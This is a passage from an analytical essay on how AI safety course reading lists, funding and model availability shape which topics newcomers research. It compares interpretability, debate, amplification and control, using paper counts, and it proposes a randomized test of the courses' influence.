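The comparison has a larger problem, which is that most authors of safety papers may never have taken one of these courses. The survey could confirm a link to a known safety organisation, fellowship or funder for only about 600 of the 2,300 papers whose full text was available. In 2026 it was 150 of 954. If all 164 oversight papers came from those 600, they would make up

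164 / 600 ≈ 0.27

or 27% of the work by people with such links. If none did, the figure would be zero. The true figure could be anywhere in between, although the survey missed some links, which would lower the maximum. The canon clearly doesn't govern the field as a whole, but it could still have a considerable effect on the minority who come in through courses and fellowships. MATS has the most papers of any organisation by the survey's main measure, at 48, and sorting those by subfield would be a much better test.

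Interpretability research has grown quickly, but no faster than safety research as a whole, so its growth does not show that newcomers are turning away from the canon. A keyword search finds 69 preprints on interpretability in 2021 and 657 in 2025, a 9.5-fold increase. Safety preprints as a whole increased 10.9-fold over the same period. The comparison is approximate because the two searches use different keywords, but it suggests that interpretability was already ahead in 2021 and stayed there as more people arrived.

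Funders' priorities don't explain interpretability's lead very well either. In a tally of publicly recorded grants to AI safety, worth about $764 million, only about $1 million went specifically to interpretability. Scalable oversight received more money than its number of preprints would suggest. However, the tally leaves out companies' own research budgets, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both invested in interpretability. It also counts some grants only under general headings.

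AI control is another topic that courses emphasise but few conference papers cover. Two of MAIA's four core readings are about control, and Open Philanthropy marked control evaluations as a favourite topic, yet the survey found only nine papers on control. The subject is young, and some of its research probably counts as monitoring or red-teaming, or appears outside these conferences. The survey may also be missing some work on oversight, since it leaves out workshop papers, preprints that no conference accepted, and forum posts.

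### Established topics and new ones

Research on other fields suggests that most scientists prefer established topics. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used millions of biomedical abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking two when researchers studied them together in a paper. Scientists mostly repeated known links instead of making new ones. Papers with new links were more likely to become highly cited, but the extra reward did not make up for the risk of failing to publish.

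Newcomers to alignment may not choose to work on debate and amplification, even though both are widely cited. Besides being familiar, a safe topic for a first paper needs a method that works, data to try it on and reviewers who know how to judge the result. Interpretability offers these more reliably. A student can take a small open model such as GPT-2, look for the part of the network that does a particular job, and have a result in a few months.

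The early courses taught debate and amplification, both proposed in 2018, in the same week or in neighbouring weeks, and authors often cite the two in the same sentence. Despite this similar exposure, researchers have run many experiments on debate, while nobody has tried the full version of amplification on a realistic task. Debate is easier to test because it needs two copies of a model, a judge and a set of questions with known answers, whereas amplification needs someone who can split up hard problems and a model trained repeatedly on the combined answers. The canon may have introduced newcomers to both ideas, but they seem to have chosen between them for practical reasons.

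### What a shared list does for newcomers

A short, agreed list makes a field easier to join and to teach. The organiser of RAISE, an earlier online AI safety course that did not succeed, wrote in 2021 that the Cambridge course was doing better because it used existing readings instead of creating its own. Many participants told BlueDot in 2024 that they most enjoyed the sessions on scalable oversight and interpretability, because of their depth.

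Shared references also let results accumulate. Researchers can compare the early debate experiments because they all tested versions of one proposal, mostly on the same collection of stories. If each group had invented its own form of oversight, there might now be a dozen unrelated experiments and no explanation of why debate helps in some settings and not in others.

The opposing argument is that people who start from the same papers tend to ask the same questions. The main readings on oversight in these courses include none of the older research on how people rely too much on automation, although that research led Google DeepMind's researchers to a better way of helping human raters. A newcomer who had read only the 2018 proposals would be more likely to ask how to improve a debate than whether the judge is paying attention. This drawback is hard to measure because nobody can count the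 studies that people would have done after reading something else.

Published research is evidence against narrowing on a large scale, since 93% of the safety papers at these conferences are mainly about something other than scalable oversight. The courses have also broadened, adding control and the monitoring of models' reasoning while cutting back on the original papers. Narrowing is more plausible within oversight research, where debate has attracted far more experiments than market making. Debate was better known, but it also had more senior researchers behind it.

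### Why the causes are hard to separate

Courses, funding and usable models all became more plentiful in the same few years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between two versions of the Cambridge course. Researchers soon had models good enough to debate in words, open models improved and became easier to obtain, and public interest brought in students and money. Someone who began working on oversight in 2023 could have been responding to any of these.

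Course organisers also add subjects that are already growing, so a new unit may follow a trend rather than start one. Open Philanthropy's evaluators favoured areas they knew, and people usually know the areas they or their colleagues have worked in. Irving wrote a core paper on debate and later became chief scientist at an institute that funds research on it. If a newcomer reads his paper on a course and then wins a grant to study debate, it is unclear whether the reading, the money or the availability of a supervisor led them to the topic.

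The change in the course in early 2023 offers a partial test. Participants that year had twice as many weeks on scalable oversight as those in 2022, so if reading influences research, a larger share of them should have later published on the subject. But any difference would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT came out between the two groups and the 2023 applicants may already have had different interests.

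Random assignment would avoid both problems. Courses like BlueDot's already divide participants into small discussion groups. The organisers could randomly assign half the groups to read the 2018 papers and the other half to read about over-reliance on automation, with the same total reading time. They could then compare the projects the groups submit, and follow the same people for two or three years to see whether any difference lasted. The groups would need access to similar mentors and funding, because otherwise the people who read about debate might choose it only because someone was offering to supervise it.
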